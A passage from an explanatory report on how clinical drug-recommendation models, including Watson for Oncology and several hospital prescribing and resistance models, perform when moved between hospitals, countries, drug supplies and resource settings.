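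The American data consisted of 667,572 prescriptions from internal medicine clinics at two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. Chin and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The original used only the Taiwanese ratios, and the local version used ratios calculated in the same way from 607,572 of the Boston prescriptions. When both datasets contained a pair, the hybrid took the ratio from the one in which the pair occurred more frequently. Two physicians then judged 600 of the remaining prescriptions, with the clinic notes in front of them, and the team dropped four because a reviewer was not confident enough. These are the results for the other 596 at the standard threshold of Q = 1:

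| Version | Unexplained prescriptions flagged | Explained prescriptions passed | Flags that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Taiwan) | 88% | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| Local (Boston) | 81% | 75% | 67% | 77% |
| Hybrid | 76% | 91% | 84% | 85% |

The original version did about as well as the one built from the hospitals' own prescriptions, which makes sense because most links between diseases and drugs are the same in Taiwan and Boston. But the local version used less than a two-thousandth as much data, so a modest number of local prescriptions can be as useful as a far larger number of foreign ones.

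The different norms show most clearly in the cases where the original and hybrid models disagreed. The hybrid avoided 62 of the original's false alarms but missed 27 prescriptions that the original had flagged correctly. Opioid painkillers were the most common drug class in both groups, with 18 and 9 cases, which Chin and colleagues attribute to different opioid prescribing in the two countries. By Taiwanese standards, many American opioid prescriptions look unexplained. After the Boston data were added, the model accepted more of them, and the reviewers agreed with it in about two-thirds of these cases. In the rest, learning the local norm led the model to miss prescriptions that the reviewers thought were unexplained. Opioids were also by far the most common class among the unexplained prescriptions that the reviewers rated as potentially serious.

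These figures depend on how the team chose the test cases. They ran the original version first, then sampled 300 prescriptions it had flagged and 300 it had passed. In an ordinary clinic, the original would presumably flag far fewer than half of prescriptions. If it flagged one in ten, and its flags and passes were as reliable as in the sample, it would catch less than half of the unexplained prescriptions, instead of 88%. The sample also contains a high proportion of the original's false alarms, which gives the hybrid many errors to correct. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the enriched sample may overstate performance.

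A flag may also result from a missing diagnosis rather than a bad prescription. The reviewers classed one prescription as unexplained because it included methotrexate, hydroxychloroquine and folic acid for a 76-year-old man whose only coded diagnoses were epilepsy and an abnormal gait. Doctors often combine those three drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, so probably nobody had entered that diagnosis at that visit. A hospital that codes fewer diagnoses per visit would get more flags for the same prescribing.

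Only the opioid result points specifically to prescribing norms, and even that depends on the authors' interpretation. The team had to convert the Boston drug codes twice before the model could use them, and did not report how many errors this introduced. The Boston patients were also about seven years older on average, and 80% were White, while more than 97% of Taiwan's residents are of Asian ethnicity.

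### Recommenders trained on one Boston hospital

Much of the research on drug recommenders uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, used it to train a recommender called LAMO. They tuned Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to answer yes or no for each of 151 candidate drugs. On other patients from the same database, LAMO had the highest F1 of all the models tested, at 0.629, compared with 0.579 for the best conventional recommender. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.354, partly because it recommended an average of 86 drugs per patient when doctors had prescribed about 23.

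The team then tested LAMO and several of the other models on eICU, a database from more than 200 US hospitals. All of them did worse than on the Boston data. LAMO still did best, but GPT-4, which had trailed every conventional recommender in Boston, came second.

GPT-4 had not been trained on the Boston prescriptions, so it had no Boston defaults to carry over, but its score fell as well. Part of the general decline therefore probably comes from the eICU data, which may contain less useful information for any model. The conventional recommenders' scores fell so far that GPT-4 overtook them, so they must also have lost something they had learned in Boston. That could be the hospital's norms, but Zhao and colleagues emphasise coding. Conventional recommenders receive each diagnosis as a position in a fixed list of codes and cannot interpret a code that isn't on the list, whereas language models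 receive the name of the disease in words.

Coding can greatly affect accuracy even within one hospital. When Zhao and colleagues gave LAMO bare code identifiers instead of disease names, its F1 on the Boston data was only 0.435. They also tested several models on later patients from the same hospital, which had gradually switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Every model's accuracy declined over time, but the average number of drugs per visit also changed, from 23.4 in the MIMIC-III data to 14.4 in the 2008–2010 data and 9.5 in the 2017–2019 data. A recommender trained on long drug lists will tend to recommend too many drugs for patients with short ones, even if every suggestion is reasonable.

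The eICU test cannot show how much of the decline came from differences in prescribing norms, because Zhao and colleagues scored recommendations by whether they matched the actual prescriptions. When local clinicians had prescribed something else, this method penalised a recommendation of Boston's preferred drug as much as a harmful one.

In *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system*, Lange, Mehta and colleagues (2025) scored recommendations by patients' outcomes instead. They trained their model on 1,152 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. For a new patient, the model finds the seven most similar past patients and ranks antipsychotics by how well those patients did. The team measured this with an "affinity score" from 0 (poor) to 1 (good), which averages time between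 admissions, time between drug changes, length of stay and number of visits, and subtracts a penalty for switching drugs.

The team then tested the model on 32 patients from Northwestern Memorial HealthCare in Chicago. The ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when drugs with good outcomes appear near the top of the model's three recommendations. It fell from 0.490 in Boston to 0.432 in Chicago. The prediction error, the typical gap between a patient's predicted and actual affinity scores, rose from 0.116 to 0.498. The team concluded that the system appears to maintain the quality of its recommendations across institutions.

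That conclusion is too favorable to the model. Affinity scores run from 0 to 1, so always predicting 0.5 can't produce an error above 0.5. The model's error in Chicago was about that high, and its error on 66 patients from earlier years at the Boston hospital was even higher, at 0.578.

The overall ranking score also understates how much worse the model did in Chicago. In Boston, the model did best on first visits, which made up 57% of cases there and 75% in Chicago. If it had kept its Boston score for each kind of visit, its overall score in Chicago would have been about 0.57, rather than 0.43. For first visits alone, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.38. With so few patients, some of this could be chance.

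Different norms in Chicago are a weak explanation for these results, since the model did even worse on the earlier Boston patients. The affinity score may be part of the problem. The Chicago data cover only 2020 and 2021, so no recorded gap between admissions can exceed two years, while the Boston training data span 14 years. The same patient could therefore have a different score in each database. Lange and colleagues also warn that the data come mainly from intensive care, where doctors may have used haloperidol as a sedative rather than to treat psychosis. A model cannot learn much about choosing antipsychotics for schizophrenia from prescriptions written for sedation.

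### An anticoagulant tool in three Korean hospitals

The Korean tool for checking anticoagulant orders allows a more informative comparison, because only its machine-learning part learned from the original hospital. Its rules come from national drug labelling and standard drug references. Jeong and colleagues took both parts to two other hospitals without retraining or recalibrating them, and adapted only the format of the local data. The number of alerts per 100 prescriptions changed as follows:

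| Hospital | Rule alerts | Machine-learning alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 14.4 | 4.9 | 18.9 |
| Hospital B | 20.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Hospital C, first test | 25.9 | 2.4 | 28.1 |

(Some prescriptions triggered both kinds of alert.)

Rule alerts became more common at both new hospitals. The rules had not changed, so the increase must come from the patients, the records or the prescribing there. Machine-learning alerts more than doubled at hospital B, probably because of its missing laboratory results, and halved at hospital C. Total alerts increased similarly at both hospitals, so the total alone would not show that the increases had different sources.

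Some of the extra alerts at hospital C may well be due to a coding problem. The tool infers why each patient is taking an anticoagulant, because the right dose depends on the reason. It looks for a recent diagnosis of a blood clot, then for an order from orthopaedics around the time of surgery, and otherwise assumes atrial fibrillation. At the original hospital, the inferred reason matched the one pharmacists had documented for 89% of the prescriptions checked. At hospital C, 17 of 117 alerts concerned a wrong indication, compared with 1 of 88 at the original hospital. Pharmacists also judged eight of hospital C's alerts technically incorrect, compared with none at the original hospital. If doctors at hospital C record clots in a different place or under different codes, the tool would assume the wrong reason more often. Doctors there may also have prescribed more anticoagulants for unapproved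 reasons, which the published counts can't rule out.

The effect of local norms is harder to isolate, because pharmacists from both hospitals would have to judge the same alerts to show how much of the fall in useful alerts at hospital B came from the pharmacists' own standards. The tests also lasted only one to five days per hospital.

### Sepsis policies outside the unit that trained them

A model can also move between departments. The AI Clinician is a sepsis dosing policy trained on 17,083 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline, as described in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the AI Clinician to examine whether emergency departments, where key moments in sepsis care occur,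 record enough data for such a policy (*Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*).

A patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has fewer test results than one who has spent a day in intensive care, and is usually at an earlier stage of the illness. Emergency doctors are also often starting treatment that intensive-care doctors will later adjust. A policy trained in intensive care must still assign the new patient to one of its 750 states. If its suggestions then differ from what emergency doctors do, the disagreement alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is missing data, a different stage of illness or different norms.

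Other researchers have tested sepsis policies on records from outside hospitals, but good results on these records are weak evidence that a policy would work there. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (2023) applied its policy to the records of 1,500 patients from an outside intensive-care database and estimated that 95.8% would survive under it. No patient was treated according to the policy, so the figure depends on the same kind of calculation from old records that caused problems in the earlier sepsis work. Even the weakest of the five algorithms compared had an estimated survival rate of 93.4%. The researchers also selected patients with fewer missing values, which removes one of the main difficulties of moving to a new hospital. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, warns that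 these policies may not generalise across settings or changing practice patterns.

### Predicting resistance instead of prescriptions

One way to keep doctors' choices from becoming a model's defaults is to train it to predict laboratory results instead of prescriptions. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict antibiotic resistance, using 7.5 million laboratory results from four US academic medical centres in California, North Carolina, Texas and Massachusetts. For each antibiotic, a model uses the patient's record to estimate whether the drug will work against the bacteria that the laboratory later grows from a sample.

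Models trained only at Stanford, the Californian centre, still transferred unevenly. Among the models for inpatient urine samples, the vancomycin model's AUROC fell the most, from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 in North Carolina. A model can therefore perform worse at a new hospital even when it does not predict doctors' choices.

The team then trained models on data from all four centres, with and without a label for the hospital. The label made almost no difference (the median change in AUROC was less than 0.001), so the team left it out of the released models. One could conclude that resistance depends on biology, and that a model trained on enough varied patients doesn't need a hospital label. Prescribing models would then need local information mainly because prescribing habits differ between hospitals.

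The result does not support so strong a conclusion, mostly because AUROC measures only ranking, and the team calculated it separately within each hospital. Suppose a drug fails twice as often in Texas as in California for otherwise identical patients. A hospital label would let the model raise its estimate of resistance for every Texas patient, but their ranking would not change, so the AUROC within Texas would stay the same.

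A model can rank patients well without knowing which hospital they are in and still give probabilities that are wrong for that hospital. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on three centres, tested them on the fourth, and then shifted the predictions to match the fourth centre's overall resistance rate. This improved calibration in 15 of 20 cases and reduced the average calibration error from 0.044 to 0.033. In a simulated hospital where 40% of results were resistant, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The team used each centre's actual resistance rate, which a hospital would not know in advance, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

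The label may also be redundant because other data already identify the hospital. The models use a national index of neighbourhood deprivation, from 1 (least deprived) to 100 (most deprived). The median patient's score was 3 at Stanford, 49 in Texas and 80 in North Carolina, so a patient from a neighbourhood with a score of 85 is much more likely to be in North Carolina than at Stanford. The Massachusetts centre calculated its scores differently. Deprivation was among the ten most influential variables in 15 of the 23 released models, and the team says such associations may partly reflect sites and their care processes.

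Resistance depends partly on which antibiotics local doctors have used in the past, and the models rely heavily on patients' earlier resistant infections and antibiotic treatments. Doctors also decide whose samples go to the laboratory. Each centre used its own rules to infer results for drugs that the laboratory had not tested, and these inferred results made up 7% of the data in North Carolina and 21% at Stanford.

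Prescribing habits can also enter a model through the timing of records. In the Stanford data, 54% of culture orders initially appeared to come from patients who had already received an antibiotic, because the records gave only the day of each event. Doctors may have chosen many of those antibiotics in response to the suspected infection, and the model is meant to inform that choice. The team therefore removed all same-day records.

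Differences in coding probably matter less here than in the other tests, because the team standardised drug names and kept only the variables that all four centres recorded. Patient mix is a more plausible cause of the uneven transfer. For example, ampicillin works against nearly all samples of one common bacterium, *Enterococcus faecalis*, and almost none of another, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Hospitals that see these infections in different proportions will have different results for ampicillin, even if each bacterium responds to the drug the same way everywhere.

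The team also tested the Stanford-only models on all the patients at the other centres but the pooled models on only a fraction of them, so the difference in scores may partly reflect different patients. The comparison of pooled models with and without the label covered only four American academic centres, and the models had trained on data from all of them. It therefore provides little evidence about community hospitals or hospitals abroad.

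A fairer test of whether biology or habit explains the differences in prescribing between hospitals would train two models on the same patients at the same hospitals. One would predict the laboratory result and the other the doctor's choice of antibiotic. Researchers would then measure how much adding the hospital's name as an input improved each model's log loss. If it improved only the predictions of the doctor's choice, habit would be the more likely explanation. If it improved both, some of the difference in prescribing could be a sensible response to local resistance.

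## Drug availability and the case of Watson for Oncology

Doctors at two hospitals can agree on the best drug for a patient and still prescribe differently, because one hospital cannot get it. Four limits can put a drug out of reach. The national regulator may not have approved it, or the patient's insurance may not pay for it. The hospital may leave it off the formulary, or reserve it for cases that a specialist has cleared. And a drug that passes all these tests can still run short for a few months. A model trained on records learns about these limits only through the traces they leave in past prescriptions:

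| Limit | Trace in the records | What a model is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| No national approval | No prescriptions anywhere in the country, then a sudden start | Never to recommend the drug |
| No reimbursement | Some prescriptions, mostly for patients who can pay | To recommend it by insurance, address or another sign of income |
| Off the formulary, or restricted | Few prescriptions here, perhaps many at a neighbouring hospital | The local substitute |
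| Temporary shortage | A sudden drop in one drug, a rise in others, then a recovery | Whichever drug was in stock during the training period |

A recommender can rank only the drugs on a fixed list, such as the 161 that Xiao and colleagues used. If a drug is on the list but nobody in the training data received it, log loss pushes its probability towards zero, just as it would for a drug that doctors avoided because it was dangerous.

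The reverse problem occurs when a familiar drug becomes unavailable. A patient's record doesn't include the pharmacy's stock or the insurer's rules, so the model receives the same input and makes the same recommendation before and after a drug runs out. The prescribing frequency it learned also combines access with preference, as in the earlier example of three hospitals that all gave drug X to 80% of patients, and this becomes a problem when access changes.

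Suppose every patient at one hospital can get a drug, and doctors choose it for 30% of them. At another hospital, only 30% of patients can pay for the drug, and doctors prescribe it to everyone who can. The prescribing rate is 30% at both. If insurers start to cover the drug, the rate should rise to 100% at the second hospital and stay at 30% at the first, but no one could predict this difference from the prescribing rates alone.

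### Two shortages in one hospital's records

The University of Virginia's health system ran short of two antibiotics in turn between March 2015 and February 2017. Park, Gillis-Crouch and colleagues (2021), in *Consecutive Antibiotic Shortages Highlight Discrepancies between Microbiology and Prescribing Practices*, tracked what its doctors prescribed for abdominal infections before, during and after. Piperacillin-tazobactam, the antibiotic they had used most, ran short first. Many switched to cefepime, which then ran short as well. These are the days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days in hospital:

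| Antibiotic | Before | Piperacillin-tazobactam shortage | Cefepime shortage | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 22.3 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| Cefepime | 4.9 | 14.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Ceftriaxone | 4.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Metronidazole | 15.3 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Meropenem | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| All antibiotics | 76.0 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 53.8 |

Over four years, piperacillin-tazobactam's share of all treatment days went from 29% to 2%, then to 24% and 31%. A model trained on the first year would have kept recommending the drug in the second, when the pharmacy barely had any. Training on all four years together would have produced an estimated share of about 20%, which didn't match any single year.

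When piperacillin-tazobactam was missing, doctors nearly tripled their use of cefepime, used 74% more metronidazole and used slightly less meropenem. The rise in metronidazole makes sense because guidelines for these infections pair it with cefepime, whereas piperacillin-tazobactam can be used alone. Deleting the missing drug from a model's list and scaling up the rest would have predicted the wrong substitutes, because it would have raised each of the other antibiotics by 38%.

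Meropenem use stayed flat because doctors in Virginia needed permission from the antibiotic stewardship team to use it throughout the four years. *Empirical use of temocillin in hospitalized patients* describes a four-month shortage of piperacillin-tazobactam at another hospital, where meropenem use rose by 44% and use of temocillin, rarely used before, rose about fiftyfold. Models trained at the two hospitals during their shortages would have learned different substitutes for the same drug.

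Cefepime was the popular substitute, but not necessarily a good one. Its main advantage over ceftriaxone is that it also kills *Pseudomonas*, but when Park and colleagues reviewed 416 cases in detail, laboratories had identified a cause in 92 and found *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in only three. The hospital's guidance favoured more use of ceftriaxone. Doctors needed authorisation to prescribe the scarce drug, and the team suspects that many chose cefepime to avoid asking. A model trained on that year's data would have learned cefepime as the hospital's default for abdominal infection.

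### How one hospital's preferences entered Watson

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals for advice on cancer treatment, is the best-documented case of a treatment recommender being used in countries with different drug supplies. Staff entered a patient's details, and the software sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red).

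Doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did the sorting. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three of the hospital's specialists went through clinical scenarios with five IBM engineers and decided which treatments should be green. One scenario was a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence on what to do next, but they gave an answer because the software required one.

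Watson also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display beside a recommendation that its training had already determined. A study could conflict with the recommendation it accompanied. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw Watson recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only for patients whose cancer had spread there, and the study that Watson displayed in support was about such patients.

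Watson's trainers deliberately taught it their hospital's habits, which a model trained on records picks up as a by-product. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that where no trial exists, the hospital's vast experience is the next best guide. That is a reasonable defence of the advice for a patient in New York, but a weaker one for a patient in a country where the recommended treatment is not sold. Later training sessions with real cases did not fix this, because those patients also came from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

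Most of Watson for Oncology's customers were outside the United States. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, but only two American hospitals had adopted it, and IBM did more business in India and Southeast Asia. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. IBM said hospitals could customise the software for local drugs and costs. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok did so, but its oncologists saw little point in software that returned the guidance they had just put into it.

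In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that reported, in words that Fortune (2018) quotes, "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the documents largely blamed the training, which had used a small number of invented patients and the expertise of a few specialists for each cancer instead of "guidelines or evidence". Fortune reported that no patients had come to harm. IBM disputed the account. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, and that 230 hospitals used the software. (The version of the statement in Fortune gives 230 as the number using its oncology and genomics products together.)

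IBM scaled back its hospital business that year, KFF Health News later reported. In 2022 it sold its health division's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which named the new company Merative, according to Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

### Two lung cancer studies in China

Watson reached China in March 2017, and within about 18 months more than 70 institutions were using it. Chinese oncologists began to compare its recommendations with their own decisions. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer admitted to Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing between 2014 and 2018. A senior doctor entered the cases into Watson without knowing what treatment each patient had received.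 A case counted as concordant if Watson listed the actual treatment as "recommended" or "for consideration".

By that rule, 121 cases (73.3%) were concordant and 44 were not. In 28 of the 44, the patient had received icotinib or nedaplatin. Chinese regulators had approved both drugs and American regulators had approved neither, so Watson did not offer them. But it did offer close relatives. Icotinib blocks EGFR, a protein that drives some lung cancers, as does gefitinib, and nedaplatin is a derivative of cisplatin. Counting each pair as equivalent brings the total to 149 of 165, and this matches the paper's own adjusted figure of 90.3%. (The paper's discussion section gives 16 patients on icotinib where its results give 18. With 16, the figure would be 89%.)

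So in most of these disagreements, the doctors had chosen a type of treatment that Watson accepted, but the specific drug was not on its list. Of the remaining patients, nine had received one chemotherapy drug instead of the recommended two. The team explains that some were around 80 and had organs too weak for a platinum drug, despite good official fitness scores. Changing the drug list would not fix this problem, because the fitness score used as input missed their frailty.

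The figure of 90% hides a much larger mismatch in the other direction. Only five of the 165 patients had received a treatment that Watson marked "recommended":

| What counts as a match | Patients | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended" only | 5 | 3.0% |
| "Recommended" or "for consideration" | 121 | 73.3% |
| The same, with icotinib and nedaplatin as equivalents | 149 | 90.3% |

For many of these patients, Watson's top recommendation was an immunotherapy drug such as pembrolizumab, which Chinese regulators had not yet approved when the hospital treated them. For patients with EGFR mutations, it was osimertinib, which China had approved only for tumours with one particular mutation and which insurance covered only in some provinces. Watson's options also lacked two drugs that the hospital had. Because the hospital could not get several of the top recommendations, an oncologist in Beijing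 who considered only the green options would have found almost nothing to prescribe.

Some of this gap is due to timing rather than location. The team used a May 2019 version of Watson to judge treatments that patients had started as early as 2014, and lung cancer treatment changed quickly in those years. An American hospital's records from 2014 would also have matched the 2019 software poorly.

*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of this delay by studying 182 lung cancer patients who started treatment in late 2017 at the Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha. Watson could not handle 33 of the cases. Of the other 149, 98 (65.8%) were concordant, including 63 at the "recommended" level.

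The overall concordance rate is close to Beijing's, but most of the disagreements here were about the timing of treatment. In 34 of the 51, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, while the hospital had given one after the other. Only seven involved local drugs (icotinib, or Endostar in place of bevacizumab). Liu and colleagues calculate that concordance would rise to about 93% if Watson accepted both the local drugs and the local timing. Accepting only the drugs, the adjustment the Beijing team made, would bring it to 70% (105 of 149).

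Both schedules are available in China and the United States, so the difference in timing reflects a difference in norms. Both Chinese teams say that their patients often cannot tolerate the two treatments together. The teams may be right, but neither study compared patient outcomes on the two schedules. Counting all 34 cases as matches assumes that the hospital chose correctly in every one.

The mix of patients explains why the two hospitals' disagreements differed. Combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy is mainly a treatment for stage III disease, before the cancer has spread to distant organs. In Changsha, 40% of patients were at stage III, and concordance among them was 42%, compared with 89% at stage IV. In Beijing, 84% of patients were at stage IV, and 26% had known EGFR mutations, compared with 5% in Changsha, so more of them were candidates for icotinib. The overall concordance rates,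 73% and 66%, don't show that Beijing needed a longer drug list and Changsha needed a decision about radiotherapy.

### When insurance decides

Reimbursement had a large effect in South Korea, where one national insurer covers the population. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients with Advanced Gastric Cancer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team at Gachon Gil Medical Center chose a treatment Watson labelled "recommended" for 27 of 65 patients (41.5%). Agreement rose to 57 patients (87.7%) when treatments labelled "for consideration" were also counted. The national insurance did not cover several of the regimens that Watson put first, and three patients refused a recommended drug because they would have had to pay for it.

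The most common reason for departing from the green option, in 19 of 38 cases, was the use of S-1, a chemotherapy combination that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Choi and colleagues write that Watson had no information on S-1, but that cannot fully explain these cases. Only eight patients remained discordant when "for consideration" options also counted as agreement, so Watson must have listed the treatment given to at least 11 of the 19 as an acceptable alternative.

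A change in insurance coverage can also make a default wrong. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of Watson, including one of 656 Korean patients with colorectal cancer. Among those with metastatic disease, concordance was 64.2% before the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs and 20.3% afterwards. Doctors switched to the biologics as soon as patients could afford them, but Watson still ranked the older regimens first. The patients' disease was the same in both periods, so this is concept shift within a single country, caused by a change in payment rules.

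In China, the effect of cost appears in the difference between urban and rural patients. In *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Real Clinical Practice* (2020), Zou, Tang and colleagues examined 246 women with cervical cancer at the same Changsha hospital as the lung study. Overall concordance was 72.8%, but it was 96.3% for women registered in cities and 61.2% for those registered in the countryside, who accounted for 64 of the 67 disagreements. National approval and the hospital formulary were the same for both groups. Eighteen women turned down bevacizumab because of its cost, which Chinese insurance did not cover for cervical cancer. In another 28 cases, doctors replaced cisplatin with nedaplatin because of cisplatin's effects on the stomach and gut.

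Money probably explains part of the gap between urban and rural patients, though rural patients may also have been older or sicker. Either way, a model trained on this hospital's records would learn not to recommend bevacizumab for women from the countryside, even after insurers began to cover it or at a hospital where it was free.

Wu and colleagues summarise a Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer in which Watson's recommendation matched the hospital team's for only 28 of 102 patients. In 30 of the 74 mismatches, Watson had recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a type of targeted drug that China had not yet approved.

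Availability was a minor cause of disagreement elsewhere. In the review's largest study of Watson, with 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, concordance was 56%. Doctors attributed 11% of the disagreements to treatments that China lacked, 8% to treatments that Watson lacked, and 48% to their own clinical judgment. They attributed the remaining 33% to Watson departing from the main American guidelines. One would expect such departures from software that a single American hospital had trained, and a list of drugs available in China would not have prevented them.

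### What agreement with Watson measured

The review's text gives a concordance range of 23.2% to 95.8%, but its table also lists a result of 11.9%. The lowest and highest results come from the same Chinese study, which found agreement for five of 42 patients with gastric cancer (11.9%) and 23 of 24 with ovarian cancer (95.8%), so the type of cancer can matter more than the country. Studies also defined agreement differently. Some counted only "recommended" treatments, while most also counted those listed "for consideration". Including the second group raised the Korean gastric result from 42% to 88%.

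Agreement was high in India, at 93% of 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore. An early study in Thailand found rates from 76% for breast cancer to 91% for lung cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that regional guidelines often explained the differences. Lower rates may have been less likely to be published. A hospital in Copenhagen found agreement of about 33%, never published the result and decided not to buy the software.

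Nearly all of these studies were retrospective, covered a few hundred patients or fewer at one hospital, and measured quality only by concordance. A few also reported survival. In one, gastric cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors depart from standard treatment most often for patients who are old, frail or very ill, and those patients would tend to die sooner whatever treatment they received.

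Concordance may also depend on who the doctors are. At a New Jersey cancer centre, McNamara and colleagues showed breast cancer cases to three specialists. One had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and she chose Watson's "recommended" option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be chance (P = 0.1), but its direction is consistent with Watson reproducing that hospital's habits.

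The same study tested ten oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. They chose a treatment that Watson rated acceptable in 75.5% of cases without its advice and 95.3% after seeing it, while the specialists' choices barely changed. The advice may well have improved the non-specialists' choices, since the specialists' unaided choices also mostly agreed with Watson. But it also means that a default has the most influence on the doctors least able to tell whether it suits their patients. According to Scientific American, doctors at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed a version of Watson adapted in Thailand almost 100% of the time, so concordance there reflected how readily they followed its advice.

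The most informative test came from Bumrungrad, the Bangkok hospital. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) compared 313 pairs of treatments, each consisting of Watson's recommendation and the choice of the patient's doctor. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was Watson's. The study included only recommended treatments that were available in Thailand, which removed most of the availability problem in advance. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors.

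The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs (53%). In another 53, the panel found both acceptable, preferring Watson's in 18 and the doctor's in 14. A study that counted only "recommended" treatments as matches would have scored all 53 as failures. In the other 94 pairs, the panel rejected Watson's choice alone in 47, the doctor's alone in 19, and both in 28. Including the 28 where it rejected both, the panel rejected 47 (15%) of the treatments its own hospital's doctors had given, partly because practice had changed between treatment in 2017–18 and the review in 2019.

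The panel rejected 75 of Watson's choices (24%), even though all of those treatments were in principle available to Thai patients. In its notes, the panel described one chemotherapy as too toxic for a 75-year-old and one drug as less affordable than the doctor's choice. But "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices, so the panel may have rejected some choices because they were unfamiliar at Bumrungrad rather than bad for the patient.

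## Resource limits and trials in African clinics

A clinic may stock a drug and still be the wrong place to prescribe it, because many drugs also require laboratory tests, repeat visits or a nearby hospital. Language models learn mostly from text from countries where doctors can take these for granted. Researchers have tested models in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria and on questions from health workers in Rwanda. The results suggest that prescribing defaults from richer countries cause some of a model's mistakes in poorer ones, but do not show that they cause most of them.

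### How resources change the right prescription

A missing test result means something different where staff rarely run the test. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have poor kidney function, and that doctors order a kidney test for 90% of these patients and 30% of the rest. Among the patients with no result, only 1.6% have poor kidney function:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.016

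A clinic with the same kinds of patients but no laboratory has no results for anyone, so the figure there is 10%. A model trained at the hospital would treat a missing result as a sign of healthy kidneys and might recommend a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. This is concept shift, because the right prescription for the same record differs between the two places. Doctors at both would agree on the dose if they knew the patient's kidney function.

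Some drugs are safe only if staff can monitor the patient. Gentamicin, part of the most common regimen in the British sepsis guidelines, can damage the kidneys and hearing, so hospitals check kidney function and blood levels of the drug during treatment. Warfarin, an older anticoagulant, needs regular blood tests throughout treatment because too low a dose allows clots and too high a dose causes bleeding. For a patient who lives a day's journey from a laboratory, a drug that works slightly less well but needs no tests may be the better choice. A model that predicts prescriptions from the patient's record up to the time of prescribing has no information about whether later tests will be possible.

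Resources also change the threshold for acting. Let p be the chance that a patient has a certain infection, H the harm of treating someone who does not have it, and B the harm of leaving someone who does have it untreated today. If no test is available, treating is better than waiting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H / (B + H)

B is small if an untreated patient can come back for treatment, and large if the patient can't.

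Take an adult with a fever and a 20% chance of a bacterial infection that needs an antibiotic. In invented units, an unnecessary course of the drug does 1 unit of harm, counting side effects, cost and resistance. Missing the infection does 20 units of harm, or only 2 if the patient returns two days later and gets the drug then. Assume that a test for the infection is always right. It costs 0.1 units at a clinic with its own laboratory and 3 units if the patient has to travel to another town. The expected harm of each choice is then:

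| Clinic | Wait | Treat now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory on site, patient can return | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Test first |
| No laboratory nearby, patient can return | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Wait |
| No laboratory nearby, patient cannot return | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Treat now |

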